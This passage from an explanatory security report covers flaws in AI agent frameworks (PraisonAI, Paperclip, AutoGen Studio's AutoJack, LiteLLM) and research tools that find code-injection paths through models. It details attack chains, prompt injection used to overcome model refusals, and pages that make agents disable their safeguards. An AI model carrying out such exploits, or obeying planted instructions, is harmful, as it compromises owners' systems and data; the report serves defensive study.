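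The last row concerns the newer `serve agents` command, which Clark recommended in May as a replacement for the older server, partly because it supports an API key. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-55534* (2026) records that from version 4.6.34 until 4.6.58, the command accepted the key but let callers in without it. DevGuard's *GHSA-r7v3-x45f-g7hp* (2026) calls the key a "no-op flag". The new server listened only on its own machine by default, which protected owners who kept that setting but not those who trusted the key and opened the server to a network.

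Another way of starting agents, from a developer's own Python code, lacked a login too. GitLab lists this flaw as an incomplete-fix variant of the earlier ones. PraisonAI's developers were fixing each server separately, much as Langflow's developers had fixed one address at a time. An owner can test the fix by sending one harmless request without a token and another with a wrong token. The server should refuse both.

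### Langchain-Chatchat: a stranger chooses the tool

Langchain-Chatchat, a separate project from LangChain, has a more dangerous version of the same mistake. Its server has an endpoint for calling tools directly, and versions up to 0.3.1.3 don't require a login to use it. The caller names a tool and supplies its arguments, and the server runs it without involving a model.

One of the server's tools runs shell commands and is always available. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-75128* (2026), commands run with the permissions of the server's user, which in the project's default Docker image is root, the account with full control of the system. The flaw is again missing authentication, but here it immediately gives a stranger RCE, whereas PraisonAI's caller can only decide when the owner's workflow runs. The score of 9.3 reflects this difference, though it uses CVSS 4.0 and isn't strictly comparable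 with PraisonAI's 7.3, which uses version 3.1.

OffSeq listed no fixed version when the record appeared on 20 October 2026 and advised owners to restrict network access to the address. Debian's *CVE-2026-7844* describes a similar flaw in the same versions' functions for listing, reading and deleting stored files, and notes that the project hadn't responded to an early report.

### Paperclip: a stranger brings an agent

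Paperclip manages groups of agents, which it calls companies. Oasis Security published three flaws in it in August 2026. In the worst, CVE-2026-41679, with a score of 10.0, the login worked but Paperclip gave new users far too much authority. Layani (2026), in *Breaking the Paperclip*, explains the sequence:

1. The attacker registers an account, which was open to anyone and didn't require a confirmed email address.
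2. The attacker requests an API key with wide powers and approves the request personally.
3. With that key, the attacker imports a company. Only the server's administrators could create a company directly, but Paperclip applied a weaker rule to imports, which have the same result.
4. The imported company includes an agent whose settings name a command. Starting the agent runs the command on the server.

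This is an authorization failure, and requiring a login does little when anyone can register for an account. *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the fix allows only administrators to import new companies.

The second flaw, scored 8.3, was simpler. The developers had to add an access check to each address separately, and they forgot several.

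The third, scored 9.6, affected developers who ran Paperclip on their own computers. In that mode, Paperclip listened only on 127.0.0.1 and treated every request as an administrator's. A hostile web page could still reach it through the developer's browser by DNS rebinding, in which the attacker points a domain name first at their own server and then at the developer's machine. The browser still treats the two as one website. Listening on 127.0.0.1 is therefore a weak substitute for a login, and PraisonAI was right to add a token as well.

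Layani describes flaws in Paperclip that Oasis found and tested, and mentions no attacks on users, although SC Media's headline used the word "exploited". Mascellino says version 2026.416.0 fixes the first two flaws and 0.3.1 fixes the third. Layani gives 2026.416.0 for all three, so owners should install at least that version.

### How many servers are exposed

Nobody appears to have published a count of PraisonAI servers on the internet, but several counts exist for AI software in general. The scanning company Censys found 267,915 servers exposing such software in July 2026, up 63 percent in nine months (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*). Of these, 113,926 ran the workflow builder n8n. Censys could read the version on 89 percent of the n8n servers, and 76 percent of those, or about 77,000, had at least one critical flaw. An earlier preview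 of the same research, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, gave a total of more than 294,000 internet addresses and showed Langflow growing by 169 percent.

An exposed server may still have a login. The security company Intruder checked whether exposed servers had one for several products, and Marr reports the results in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers the same question for MCP servers.

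| Software | Servers found | Open without a login |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama, which runs models | over 5,200 | 1,652 |
| Flowise, an agent builder | over 2,650 | 92 |
| Langflow | over 300 | 25 |
| Open WebUI, a chat page for models | over 12,000 | 24 |
| Remote MCP servers | 7,973 | 3,233 |

About a third of the Ollama servers were open, compared with 8 percent of the Langflow servers and 3 percent of the Flowise servers. Marr found servers partly by searching for names, such as those beginning with "ai", so the sample may not be typical. Counting every exposed agent builder as open would still overstate the problem many times over.

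The MCP servers are much worse, with 41 percent open. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open ones and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one, which a company had meant to keep internal, gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 MCP services that answered without a login on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 servers eight days later. Censys had begun scanning for them on 24 April, so much of the increase probably came from better coverage. About 90 services offered a tool with a name like "run\_command". Censys didn't try any of the tools, and suspects some of the servers were decoys or required a password at a later stage.

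Two sources report higher figures. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8 percent of 414 MCP servers lacked OAuth, a standard way of granting access to an account. A server without OAuth isn't necessarily open, because it can require a fixed key instead, as 29 percent of those in Zhou and colleagues' study did. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that only 2 percent of 36,769 AI endpoints had an HTTP authentication gate. A login page inside the application might not count as one, so the share that a stranger could use is probably well below 98 percent.

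## AutoGen Studio: a browsing agent that reached a local control service

By default, AutoGen Studio accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so the internet scans that found thousands of open MCP servers would miss it. In June 2026, Microsoft showed that a web page could still reach it if an AI agent on the same computer opened the page. The page could then make AutoGen Studio start any program under the developer's account, an attack Microsoft named AutoJack.

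AutoGen Studio is a visual interface for AutoGen, Microsoft Research's framework for teams of agents. Developers use it to assemble agents, give them tools and test them. It includes a control service that accepts commands from other programs, such as a command to start an MCP server. Microsoft found three weaknesses in that service: a check that accepted connections from the same machine, a login layer that skipped the MCP paths, and a handler that started any program specified in the connection.

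### From a web page to a running program

To test the attack, Microsoft's researchers built an agent called Web Content Summarizer and ran it on the same machine as AutoGen Studio. The attack took four steps:

1. A user gave the agent the address of a page and asked for a summary.
2. The agent opened the page in a headless browser, which loads pages and runs their scripts without showing a window.
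3. A script on the page opened a WebSocket, a two-way connection that stays open, to AutoGen Studio at localhost, the name a computer uses for itself. The connection's address included a description of a program to start.
4. AutoGen Studio started the program, which in this test was the Windows calculator.

AutoGen Studio launched the calculator itself, so the limits that browsers place on web pages didn't apply to it.

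The attack can succeed without deceiving the model. Prompt injection can send the agent to a hostile page, but a user may also ask for a summary of that page without knowing what is on it. Once the page loads, its script runs however the model interprets the text, so a model that resists hostile instructions offers little protection. Microsoft says its prompt filter may catch an injected instruction to visit the page but can't stop the script.

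### Why the check on local connections failed

When a script on a web page opens a WebSocket, the browser adds an Origin header, which names the site the page came from. AutoGen Studio's list of accepted origins contained only `http://127.0.0.1` and `http://localhost`, which both refer to the local machine. If a developer visits a hostile site in an ordinary browser, the header names that site, the script can't change it, and a server that checks the header refuses the connection.

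Microsoft says an agent defeats this check because it runs on the developer's machine, so anything it loads "inherits the localhost identity." This is certainly true of agents that can run code. An Origin check relies on a browser to fill in the header accurately, but a Python program can open a WebSocket without a browser and set the header to any origin.

The explanation is less convincing for the agent in the demonstration, which used a browser. A headless browser normally fills in the header as a visible one does, so the header should have contained the hostile site's name and AutoGen Studio should have refused the connection. The researchers may have served their test page from the same machine, since they describe the demonstration as local, or AutoGen Studio may never have applied its list to WebSockets. Microsoft classifies the weakness as CWE-1385, missing origin validation in WebSockets,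 and the handler code it published contains no such check. If the check was missing, a developer who opened the hostile page in an ordinary browser may also have been exposed, even without an agent.

### The confused deputy

Microsoft describes the agent as a confused deputy, which is a program with legitimate access that someone else tricks into using that access on their behalf. Developers have good reasons to let a browsing agent connect to localhost, such as testing a website they are building there. The attacker can't connect to the developer's localhost from outside, but the attacker's page uses the agent's connection to reach it.

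In the attack on Langflow's access tokens, a logged-in user's browser was the confused deputy. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) security guidance also covers the confused deputy problem in MCP proxy servers.

Checking which machine a request comes from can't prevent this, because the request comes from the permitted machine. The server has to require something the browsing agent doesn't supply automatically, such as a secret token available only to the developer's own tools. Microsoft also recommends running the agent under a separate user account, or in a separate container or virtual machine. A container normally has its own localhost, so a localhost request from a page opened inside it wouldn't reach AutoGen Studio running outside.

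### A login that skipped the MCP paths

AutoGen Studio can require users to log in with a GitHub, Microsoft or Firebase account. A piece of code called middleware checks the login before a request reaches the function that handles it. But the middleware made an exception for two groups of addresses:

```python
if path.startswith("/api/ws") or path.startswith("/api/mcp"):
    return await call_next(request)
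```

The second line passes the request on without checking it. According to a comment in the code, these paths "were intended to do their own checks." This kind of middleware can't control the handshake that opens a WebSocket in the way it controls an ordinary web request. The developers therefore left the check to the function that accepts each WebSocket, but nobody wrote that check for the MCP path.

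| Login mode | Ordinary requests | MCP connections |
|---|---|---|
| None | Open | Open |
| GitHub, Microsoft or Firebase account | Login required | Open |

An owner who switched on GitHub login would have seen a login page and had no reason to suspect that part of the server was still open. A reviewer could also have missed the mistake, which is visible only to someone who reads both the middleware and the MCP function. The exception looks reasonable in the middleware, and a reader of the MCP function could assume that the middleware had already checked the login. Langflow's developers made a similar mistake in their code for MCP callers when they overlooked a default setting.

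A short automated test would have found the problem. It would turn on a login mode, try to open every WebSocket path without logging in, and fail if any connection succeeded. Such a test would also cover paths that developers add later.

### A handler that started any program

Many MCP servers are small programs on the user's own computer. An AI application starts the program and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio), the text channels that every program has. AutoGen Studio therefore starts programs as part of normal use. For example, a developer who wants an agent to check the weather might tell it to run `python weather_server.py`.

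AutoGen Studio took the program's name and arguments from the address of the WebSocket connection. Reduced to its essentials, the handler looked like this:

```python
params = decode(websocket.query_params["server_params"])
start_program(params.command, params.args)
```

AutoGen Studio doesn't check that the program is an MCP server before starting it. The calculator can't answer MCP messages, but it is already open by the time AutoGen Studio could detect this. Microsoft classifies this weakness as operating-system command injection (CWE-78). The handler accepts a complete command, so an attacker doesn't need a trick with quotation marks like the one in Semantic Kernel's hotel filter.

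The attack was especially easy because the service read the command from the WebSocket address. A script can open a WebSocket with one line of code containing the address, so the attacker's page needed little else.

### The repair

The repaired version divides the connection into stages:

1. The developer's browser sends the program's name and arguments to AutoGen Studio in an ordinary web request.
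2. AutoGen Studio stores them under a long random identifier.
3. The browser opens a WebSocket that carries only the identifier.
4. AutoGen Studio looks up the identifier, removes the stored entry and starts the program. It refuses the connection if it doesn't recognize the identifier.

A WebSocket address can no longer contain a command. AutoGen Studio removes an identifier's entry on first use, so a second connection can't reuse the identifier.

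Microsoft also removed the MCP paths from the middleware's exceptions. Stage 1 uses an ordinary request, which the middleware can control, so when a login mode is on, someone who hasn't logged in can't store a command. The exceptions now cover `/api/ws` and `/api/maker`, and the functions behind those paths still have to make their own checks.

When the login mode is set to "none", the middleware has nothing to check. A program that can send the first request could presumably still store a command and then connect to run it. An allowlist of programs would limit the damage. Microsoft recommends one to developers of similar tools but doesn't mention one among the fixes to AutoGen Studio.

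### Which copies were vulnerable

Microsoft says that the vulnerable code "was never included in a Python Package Index (PyPI) release" and that the problem affected only developers who built AutoGen Studio from the main branch on GitHub. The researchers checked version 0.4.2.2, the current stable release, and found no MCP path in it, so the exception in that release's login layer exposes nothing.

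Microsoft's statement is too broad. The Hacker News (2026) downloaded two pre-releases from PyPI and found the vulnerable handler in both.

| Copy of AutoGen Studio | Exposed to AutoJack |
|---|---|
| Stable release 0.4.2.2 | No |
| Pre-releases 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2 | Yes |
| Main branch with MCP support, before commit b047730 | Yes |
| Main branch from commit b047730 onward | No |

Few people probably ran the pre-releases, because Python's installer, pip, ignores them unless the user asks for one. In pepy.tech's *autogenstudio* download statistics, version 0.4.2.2 accounts for about a third of a recent quarter's downloads. Neither pre-release is among the eight most popular versions, so each had at most about 1,700 downloads in that quarter, including automated ones.

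Users who installed a pre-release had the vulnerable code for months. The second pre-release came out on 23 July 2025, and MorphLLM's copy of AutoGen's changelog dates the repair to 11 March 2026. AutoGen was in maintenance by then, and the changelog shows no changes between 4 October and the repair. When The Hacker News wrote about AutoJack in June, PyPI still offered both pre-releases and had no repaired version. Pre-release users had to get the repaired code from GitHub or go back to the stable release.

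People who build AutoGen Studio from GitHub can't tell from the version number whether their copy is vulnerable. The main branch has been labeled 0.7.2 since August 2025, so a vulnerable copy from January 2026 and a repaired one from April have the same number. Owners have to check for commit b047730 instead. Microsoft also warns that company software inventories may miss Python packages installed with pip, so security teams may have to search for AutoGen Studio's files and running processes.

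Microsoft advises blocking outside traffic to port 8081, but that wouldn't stop AutoJack, because the connection to AutoGen Studio never leaves the machine. Owners who add the rule should check which port their copy uses. Microsoft's advice calls 8081 the default, but the project's own description, Microsoft's *AutoGen Studio*, gives 8080 as the default and uses 8081 in its example command.

Microsoft presents AutoJack as research and reports no real attacks. It describes AutoGen Studio as a research prototype that isn't meant for production, and tells developers who need authentication to build their own application on the AutoGen framework. A developer could follow this guidance and still be exposed, because AutoJack works on a laptop used for experiments.

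### Browsers built into coding tools

In October 2026, the security company Forever Security published a group of related flaws, called EMBRACE, in the browsers built into five AI coding tools: Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, explains that each tool gave its browser abilities that an ordinary browser never lets web pages use. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a page could read files on the developer's computer. Smith (2026), in *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets*, adds that hostile pages could steal credentials and make agents turn off their own safeguards.

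With AutoJack, the web page needed a second program, AutoGen Studio, to cause harm. In tools such as Codex and VS Code, the browser itself had too much power, so moving other local services into a container wouldn't be enough. The researchers said the flaws in Codex and VS Code were still unfixed when they published. As Cornelißen points out, Forever Security sells software that monitors AI agents, but it documented the technical details well enough for others to follow.

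### Attacks on third-party AI services

Microsoft began a series on agent frameworks in May 2026 with a post on Semantic Kernel. It promised there that the next post would cover frameworks made by other organisations, but the second post, on AutoJack, covered another Microsoft product.

In August, Microsoft (2026) investigated real break-ins involving three third-party products, LiteLLM, RAGFlow and Kestra, separately from the series. The LiteLLM case is the closest to AutoJack. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from applications to model providers, and it has endpoints for testing MCP servers that communicate over stdio. A flaw in those endpoints let a logged-in user run commands on the server (CVE-2026-42271). In some configurations, attackers could bypass the login through a flaw in Starlette, the web library LiteLLM uses (CVE-2026-48710). Microsoft thinks the intruders probably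 combined the two flaws.

This gateway was exposed to the network, so the attackers could contact it directly, without going through a browsing agent. They took model providers' keys and the database password from the gateway's environment variables, then used that password to copy more keys from its database. They also installed cryptocurrency-mining software and removed any miners that other intruders had left.

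LiteLLM required a login for its test endpoints, as AutoGen Studio now can for its MCP paths, but a flaw in another component let intruders bypass LiteLLM's login. An allowlist of programs would still have stopped them from running arbitrary commands, provided it also restricted the arguments, because allowing `python` with any arguments would let a caller run any Python code.

Microsoft believes the attackers used CVE-2026-49869 to bypass the login of Kestra, which runs automated workflows, and then created a workflow that ran shell commands. Kestra allows workflows to do this by design. The workflow could also reach the control channel of Docker, the software that ran Kestra's container, so the attackers could read other containers' passwords and keys on the same machine.

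## What studies of many frameworks have measured

People found the flaws described so far one product at a time, usually by looking closely at a popular framework. Since 2023, several research groups have instead each run one method across many projects and counted the results. One group also tested how well AI agents can repair such flaws.

### Following data from a source to a sink

Most of these studies build on taint analysis, a method that security researchers developed long before language models. It marks data from an untrusted source as tainted, follows the mark from one variable to the next, and raises an alarm if tainted data reaches a sink. Suppose a pizza shop's website calculates the price of three pizzas like this:

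```python
price = request.form["price"]      # source
formula = price + " * 3"
total = eval(formula)              # sink
```

A visitor enters 8, and the shop displays 24. An analysis tool marks `price` because it comes from a visitor, marks `formula` because the program builds it from `price`, and reports the last line. If the program first converted the price to a whole number, the tool could remove the mark, because a number can't contain code.

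The shop then adds a language model so that visitors can ask in their own words:

```python
question = request.form["question"]  # source
reply = model.ask(question)
total = eval(reply)                  # sink
```

A visitor asks what three pizzas cost at 8 euros each, and the model replies "8 * 3". The visitor's question influences what `eval()` runs, but it is turned into a formula inside the model, where the analysis has no code to follow. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) reports that established tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep treat the model's reply as opaque and never mark it as tainted, so they stop tracking the visitor's input at the second line.

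Agent frameworks also break the trail in another place. After reading a tool call, an agent typically runs something like this:

```python
result = tools[reply.name].run(reply.argument)
```

The model chooses the name while the program is running, so an analysis of the code alone can't determine which function this line will call. Treating the line as a possible call to any function produces false alarms, while ignoring it misses real flaws.

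A cruder scanner that flagged every `eval()` call would catch the mistake in the pizza shop example, but it would also flag a script that only its developer runs.

### LLMSmith and the first counts

Later researchers usually compare their tools with LLMSmith, which Tong Liu and colleagues presented in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2024). LLMSmith avoids tracing data through the model by following function calls instead. It finds each call to a dangerous function and checks whether a chain of calls leads to it from a function users can reach. In LangChain's mathematics chain, for example, the calls led from the function that accepted a question to `exec()`. Liu and colleagues then tested the candidate flaws with prompts.

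*A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports that LLMSmith's early results included 13 flaws in six frameworks, and that 12 of the flaws allowed RCE. The LLMSmith researchers also tested 51 applications and found 17 vulnerable, 16 to RCE and one to SQL injection. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian report that the final version of the study listed 20 flaws across 11 frameworks, and that 11 of the flaws had CVE identifiers.

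A chain of calls proves that a program can reach `exec()`, but not that an attacker controls the text passed to it. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared its own tool, AgentFuzz, with LLMSmith on 20 agents. All of AgentFuzz's reports were real flaws, and its precision was 33 times LLMSmith's. This implies that only about 3 percent of LLMSmith's reports were real, with more than 30 false alarms for each real flaw.

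### Running the agent with AgentFuzz

AgentFuzz avoids most false alarms by running the agent. It uses fuzzing, which means trying many automatically varied inputs:

1. It searches the code for sinks and the chains of calls that lead to them.
2. A language model reads the names of the functions along a chain and writes a request that should make the agent use them. For a calculator, the request might be "Calculate the result of 1+1".
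3. AgentFuzz sends the request and records how close the program came to the sink.
4. If the agent chose the wrong tool, AgentFuzz rewrites the request. If a condition in the code blocked the way, it works out which value would satisfy the condition and puts that value in the request.
5. It reports a flaw only when a harmless test expression actually arrives at the sink.

The 20 agents contained 828 sinks. AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the agents, and 23 of the flaws had CVE identifiers when the paper appeared. AgentFuzz needed about two hours of computing per flaw and at most $6.90 in model fees per agent.

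Liu and colleagues then checked whether an attacker could do damage with each flaw, since a model that passes on a harmless test expression may refuse a hostile one. All 34 flaws were exploitable. In 14 cases they needed prompt injection to overcome the model's refusal or the developer's instructions, and in five of these they also had to bypass restrictions on the code. In the other 20 cases the model passed the hostile text along without prompt injection. They tested GPT-4o, and a newer model might refuse more often.

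They also noticed that agent developers often put a defense in the prompt when a few lines of code would have worked better. The prompt in Microsoft's TaskWeaver, for instance, included the instruction that the model "must reject the User's request if it contains potential security risks".

To estimate what AgentFuzz had missed, Liu and colleagues examined 83 of the sinks it had passed as safe. Users couldn't influence 78 of them, and strict checks protected another four. The last was a real flaw. The agent stored the attacker's text and ran it only after a second message. They take this as a sign that AgentFuzz misses little. But at that rate, it would have missed about ten flaws among the nearly 800 sinks it passed, in addition to the 34 it found. A single case is too few for a firm estimate.

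### Treating the model's reply as the source

AgentFuzz needs a working copy of each agent, which limits how many it can test. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes code without running it, as earlier work did, but starts tracing from the model's reply, which it marks as tainted. In the pizza example, tracing starts at `reply`, so the analysis never has to look inside the model.

To recognise calls to a model, TaintP2X starts with a list of 97 functions from model providers and libraries such as LangChain, then uses a language model to spot wrappers that developers have written around them. It then looks for paths from the models' replies to 236 kinds of sink. Finally, the language model discards paths where outsiders can't influence the prompt or where the program checks the reply properly.

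Across 4,772 open-source projects, the code analysis alone flagged 263 suspicious paths, of which 95 were real by the researchers' own review. The language model then filtered out the weak ones, leaving 114, of which 78 were real. This last step cut false alarms from 168 to 36 but also removed 17 real flaws.

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that recognises functions a developer has marked as tools and treats their parameters as untrusted, because a model will fill them in. The scanner also reads MCP settings files and searches for passwords and keys left in the code. But it follows data only within a single function, so it cannot trace text that a tool passes to a helper function that calls `eval()`.

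Zhang and colleagues tested Agent Audit on 22 samples containing 42 known flaws. It found 40, with six false alarms. Semgrep found 10 and Bandit, another common scanner, found 11, both without false alarms. More than half of the 42 flaws were exposed credentials or mistakes in MCP settings. Semgrep found one of the 12 credentials and doesn't interpret MCP settings, so the comparison mostly shows that general-purpose scanners don't look for these kinds of flaws. The researchers also created the benchmark themselves, so its flaws could easily resemble the ones Agent Audit's rules were written to find.

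### AgentLens and the comparisons between tools

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines reading an agent's code with running it. AgentLens maps the agent's parts, such as its prompts, tools and approval steps, and uses an AI coding agent and databases of known flaws to mark suspicious spots. It finds paths by which outside text could reach dangerous operations, writes a conversation of up to five turns for each path, and tries it on the running agent. Security experts review the results.

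In five widely used coding agents (Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code), 70 such paths led to 44 confirmed flaws, six to 12 per agent. Testing took about 40 minutes per agent. Using several turns helps because an agent may reach a dangerous operation only partway through a task. Lee and colleagues came to a similar view in a largely manual analysis of eight coding agents. They found 15 security issues and combined them to run commands and, in four of the agents, to steal data.

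Nobody knows how many flaws the five agents contain, so Lv and colleagues also tested AgentLens on 20 published flaws in OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant. AgentLens found 15. Claude Opus 4.6, the model it uses, was also tested alone three times, and found none of the flaws in one attempt and two in each of the others. The model's training data may have included descriptions of these flaws, but that evidently didn't help it much without the map and the test conversations.

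Detection tools tend to do worse when somebody else tests them:

| Tool | In its own developers' test | In a test by developers of another tool |
|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | 20 flaws in 11 frameworks | 17 of 35 known flaws |
| AgentFuzz | 34 flaws in 20 agents | 7 of 35 known flaws; 3 flaws in Langflow and none in Aider |
| Agent Audit | 40 of 42 known flaws | No flaws in Langflow and 3 in Aider |

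He and colleagues ran the test with 35 known flaws, and TaintP2X found 27 of them. Much of its lead over the other tools comes from the range of software it can handle. LLMSmith, the oldest of the tools, could analyse only the 22 code-injection flaws. It found 17 of those and TaintP2X found 18, although the test doesn't count LLMSmith's false alarms. AgentFuzz could run on only 12 of the 35 flaws. It found seven of these and TaintP2X found ten.

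In tests by Lv and colleagues, AgentLens found 11 flaws in Langflow and eight in Aider. Agent Audit failed on Langflow, despite scoring 95 percent on its own benchmark. Its reports included dummy keys in test files, which look like leaked passwords but don't give access to anything. AgentFuzz found no flaws in Aider because none of its 30 test messages reached a sink.

AgentLens also defines flaws more broadly. For example, it found that Aider writes insecure database code after reading a coding standard supplied by an attacker. This endangers the user, but no faulty line in Aider passes the attacker's text to a sink, and AgentFuzz was not designed to find such flaws. The broader definition may explain some of AgentLens's lead over the older tools.

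### Which kinds of flaw are most common

Running code or commands is the largest category in all three studies that give a breakdown:

| What the attacker can misuse | TaintP2X: 101 reported paths | Ma and colleagues: 41 flaws that need a model | AgentLens: 12 flaws with CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code or commands | 74 | 20 | 6 |
| Database queries | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Files | 15 | Not counted separately | 2 |
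| Web requests | 9 | Not counted separately | 1 |
| Other | 2 | 14 | 2 |

The columns aren't strictly comparable. Ma and colleagues sort flaws by what the model contributes. Their last row therefore includes seven flaws in which the model chose a harmful tool or argument, four in which a web page displayed the model's output unsafely, and three in which a program misread that output. In most of the six "code injection" cases in the AgentLens column, an agent followed instructions planted in a README file, a code comment or an MCP server's reply. The clearest case of data running as program code is in MetaGPT, which imported Python modules that an attacker had left in the project folder.

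All three studies focus on attacks that pass through a model, but few published flaws in AI software involve such attacks. Ma and colleagues' 41 flaws make up 1.4 percent of the 2,888 vulnerability records they examined, and only another 75 were closely connected to language models. They report a similar share for an earlier dataset, 11 of 1,229. The remaining flaws include ordinary path errors and web-page bugs, and the missing logins in Langflow and PraisonAI would belong with them. The records also cover general machine-learning libraries that have nothing to do with agents, which lowers the percentage.

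Flaws that need a model are rare but tend to be severe, and 21 of the 41 are rated critical. Ma and colleagues report that this share is higher than among other flaws in AI software, but they give the difference as 15.5 percentage points in the abstract and 28.8 in the body of the paper, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) covers 529 flaws in 77 projects, with 50.3 percent in the application layer and 42.7 percent in the model layer. It also counts 63,243 publicly deployed applications affected by remotely exploitable flaws. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) covers 221 flaws of 60 types in 50 components, with 159 patches, according to Ma and colleagues. A flaw without a patch in such a dataset may be unrepaired, or its repair may be hard to identify in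 the project's history.

### How hard the flaws are to repair

Flaws involving a model appear to take more work to fix. Ma and colleagues found that the developers' median patch for these flaws changed 43 lines, compared with 14 for the 75 flaws in their collection that didn't need a model. Both kinds of patch usually changed a single file.

Lines of code are a poor guide to how long users had to wait for a fix. LangGraph's developers, for instance, took far longer to fix one flaw than another reported on the same day. Developers can also be slow to respond. When He and colleagues published their paper, developers had confirmed seven of the flaws TaintP2X found and fixed five.

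Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI could write the patches. They paired each of five repair programs with four models and gave them a description of each flaw. A patch counted as a success only if it blocked every version of the attack and left the software's normal features working. The tests replayed fixed model replies, so the result didn't depend on whether a live model followed an injected instruction.

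On average, the 20 combinations repaired 25.8 percent of the flaws that need a model, about 11 percentage points less than for the other flaws in AI software. The average hides large differences:

| Repair program and model | Flaws that need a model | Other flaws in AI software |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex | 54% | 56% |
| SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 55% |
| OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.5 | 29% | 52% |
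| OpenHands with GPT-4o | 7% | 17% |

The best combination did nearly as well on both kinds of flaws. Ma and colleagues conclude that flaws involving a model are inherently harder to repair, and their statistics support a gap on average. The odds of repairing these flaws were 42 percent lower in the simplest comparison, but only 22 percent lower after adjusting for program, model, programming language, severity and year together. The remaining gap may mostly disappear with stronger models, and GPT-5.2-Codex dates from 2025.

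Success also depended on the type of flaw. The best combination repaired 15 of the 20 flaws in which software runs code from a model, where the faulty call to `exec()` or `eval()` is easy to find. It repaired only two of the seven flaws involving database queries. Fifteen of the 20 combinations repaired none of the flaws involving unsafe display of model output, though there were at most four of these to try.

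The most common failure was a patch that kept the software working but still let some version of the attack through. Between 11 and 25 percent of failures, depending on the program, broke a legitimate feature. In LlamaIndex, the model could write an ATTACH database command, which creates files on the server. One AI-written patch used a blocklist of words, much as the developers of PALChain and Semantic Kernel once did. It rejected any query containing the word "attach", including harmless queries about a column with that name. LlamaIndex's developers configured the database to refuse the operation itself, however the query was worded.

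### What security researchers have studied

Most academic work on agent security deals with what goes into the model. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, screened 743 records and kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. They divided each agent into layers:

| Layer | Examples of attacks | Papers |
|---|---|---|
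| Perception | Prompt injection, jailbreaks | 56 (66%) |
| Brain | Changing the agent's goals or reasoning | 35 (41%) |
| Interaction | False messages between agents | 24 (28%) |
| Action | Tool misuse, code injection, sandbox escape | 4 (4.7%) |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one paper can cover several layers. Nearly all code-injection flaws in frameworks belong in the last row, where the consequences are usually the most serious.

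The 4.7 percent figure is probably too low, even for these 85 papers. In another table, which lists the studies that examine each type of attack, Hossain and colleagues put nine different studies under the action layer. That would be about 11 percent, still far below the share for prompt injection. One reviewer classified most of the papers and a second checked 15, so some inconsistency is understandable. The review also stops at December 2025, before TaintP2X, Agent Audit and AgentLens appeared.

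Hossain and colleagues suggest that the imbalance exists because anyone with access to a commercial model can test prompt injection in an afternoon, while studying tool calls requires a complete agent with tools, files and a machine that the researcher is willing to have compromised. They also count 3.9 papers on attacks for every paper on defenses.

### Popular projects and rising counts

AgentFuzz found flaws in 14 of 20 agents (70 percent), and TaintP2X reported them in 75 of 4,772 projects (1.6 percent). Neither number is the share of all agents that are vulnerable. AgentFuzz chose popular agents that offer a web service, because those are more exposed to attack. TaintP2X included any project with at least 50 GitHub stars that called a model and contained a sink, even if the two were unrelated. Its scanner also missed nearly a quarter of the known flaws it was tested on.

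Almost all the projects in these studies are open source, and most are popular. The five agents that AgentLens examined each have more than 24,000 stars, and Ma and colleagues took their components from a bug bounty platform, where researchers have a financial reason to search. The studies include almost no agents that companies build for internal use. The developers of those agents may be more careful than volunteers, or they may have copied the `eval()` calculator from LangChain's guide and never had an outsider review it.

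The tools' taint analysis would also mostly miss PraisonAI's disabled authentication check and Langflow's automatic login, because it follows data and a missing login isn't a flow of data. Agent Audit does look for missing authentication, but in MCP settings files.

Vulnerability counts also rise as researchers search more. LLMSmith's total grew from 13 to 20 as its developers covered more frameworks. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes a search of 20 widely used agents for a different problem, requests that exhaust a server's resources, which found 36 new flaws in 16 of them. Those flaws existed before the search, so the extra identifiers don't mean that the agents had become less safe. OpenClaw's 512 reported vulnerabilities reflect its popularity with researchers as well as the quality of its code.

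The number of CVEs is therefore a poor measure of a framework's security, as it was for Langflow. To rank frameworks fairly, a study would have to test each one with the same tool for the same amount of time, and count flaws by the same definition. Lv and colleagues came closest by testing five coding agents the same way, but the counts fall in a narrow range, from 6 to 12 flaws per agent, and the agents differ tenfold in size.

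## Whether the framework or the application is responsible for security

Three groups can prevent an attack on an agent: the maintainers who write the framework, the developers who build applications with it, and the operators who run those applications on servers. In a small company, one person may be both developer and operator. Maintainers leave much of the work to developers and operators, and many security researchers think they leave too much.

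### What maintainers leave to others

LangChain takes reports of flaws in its open-source projects through a platform called Intigriti, where it also lists what it won't accept. The right-hand column applies those rules to cases like the earlier ones:

| LangChain excludes | What this would probably rule out |
|---|---|
| Flaws in the developer's own code | A developer's tool that passes the model's text to `eval()` |
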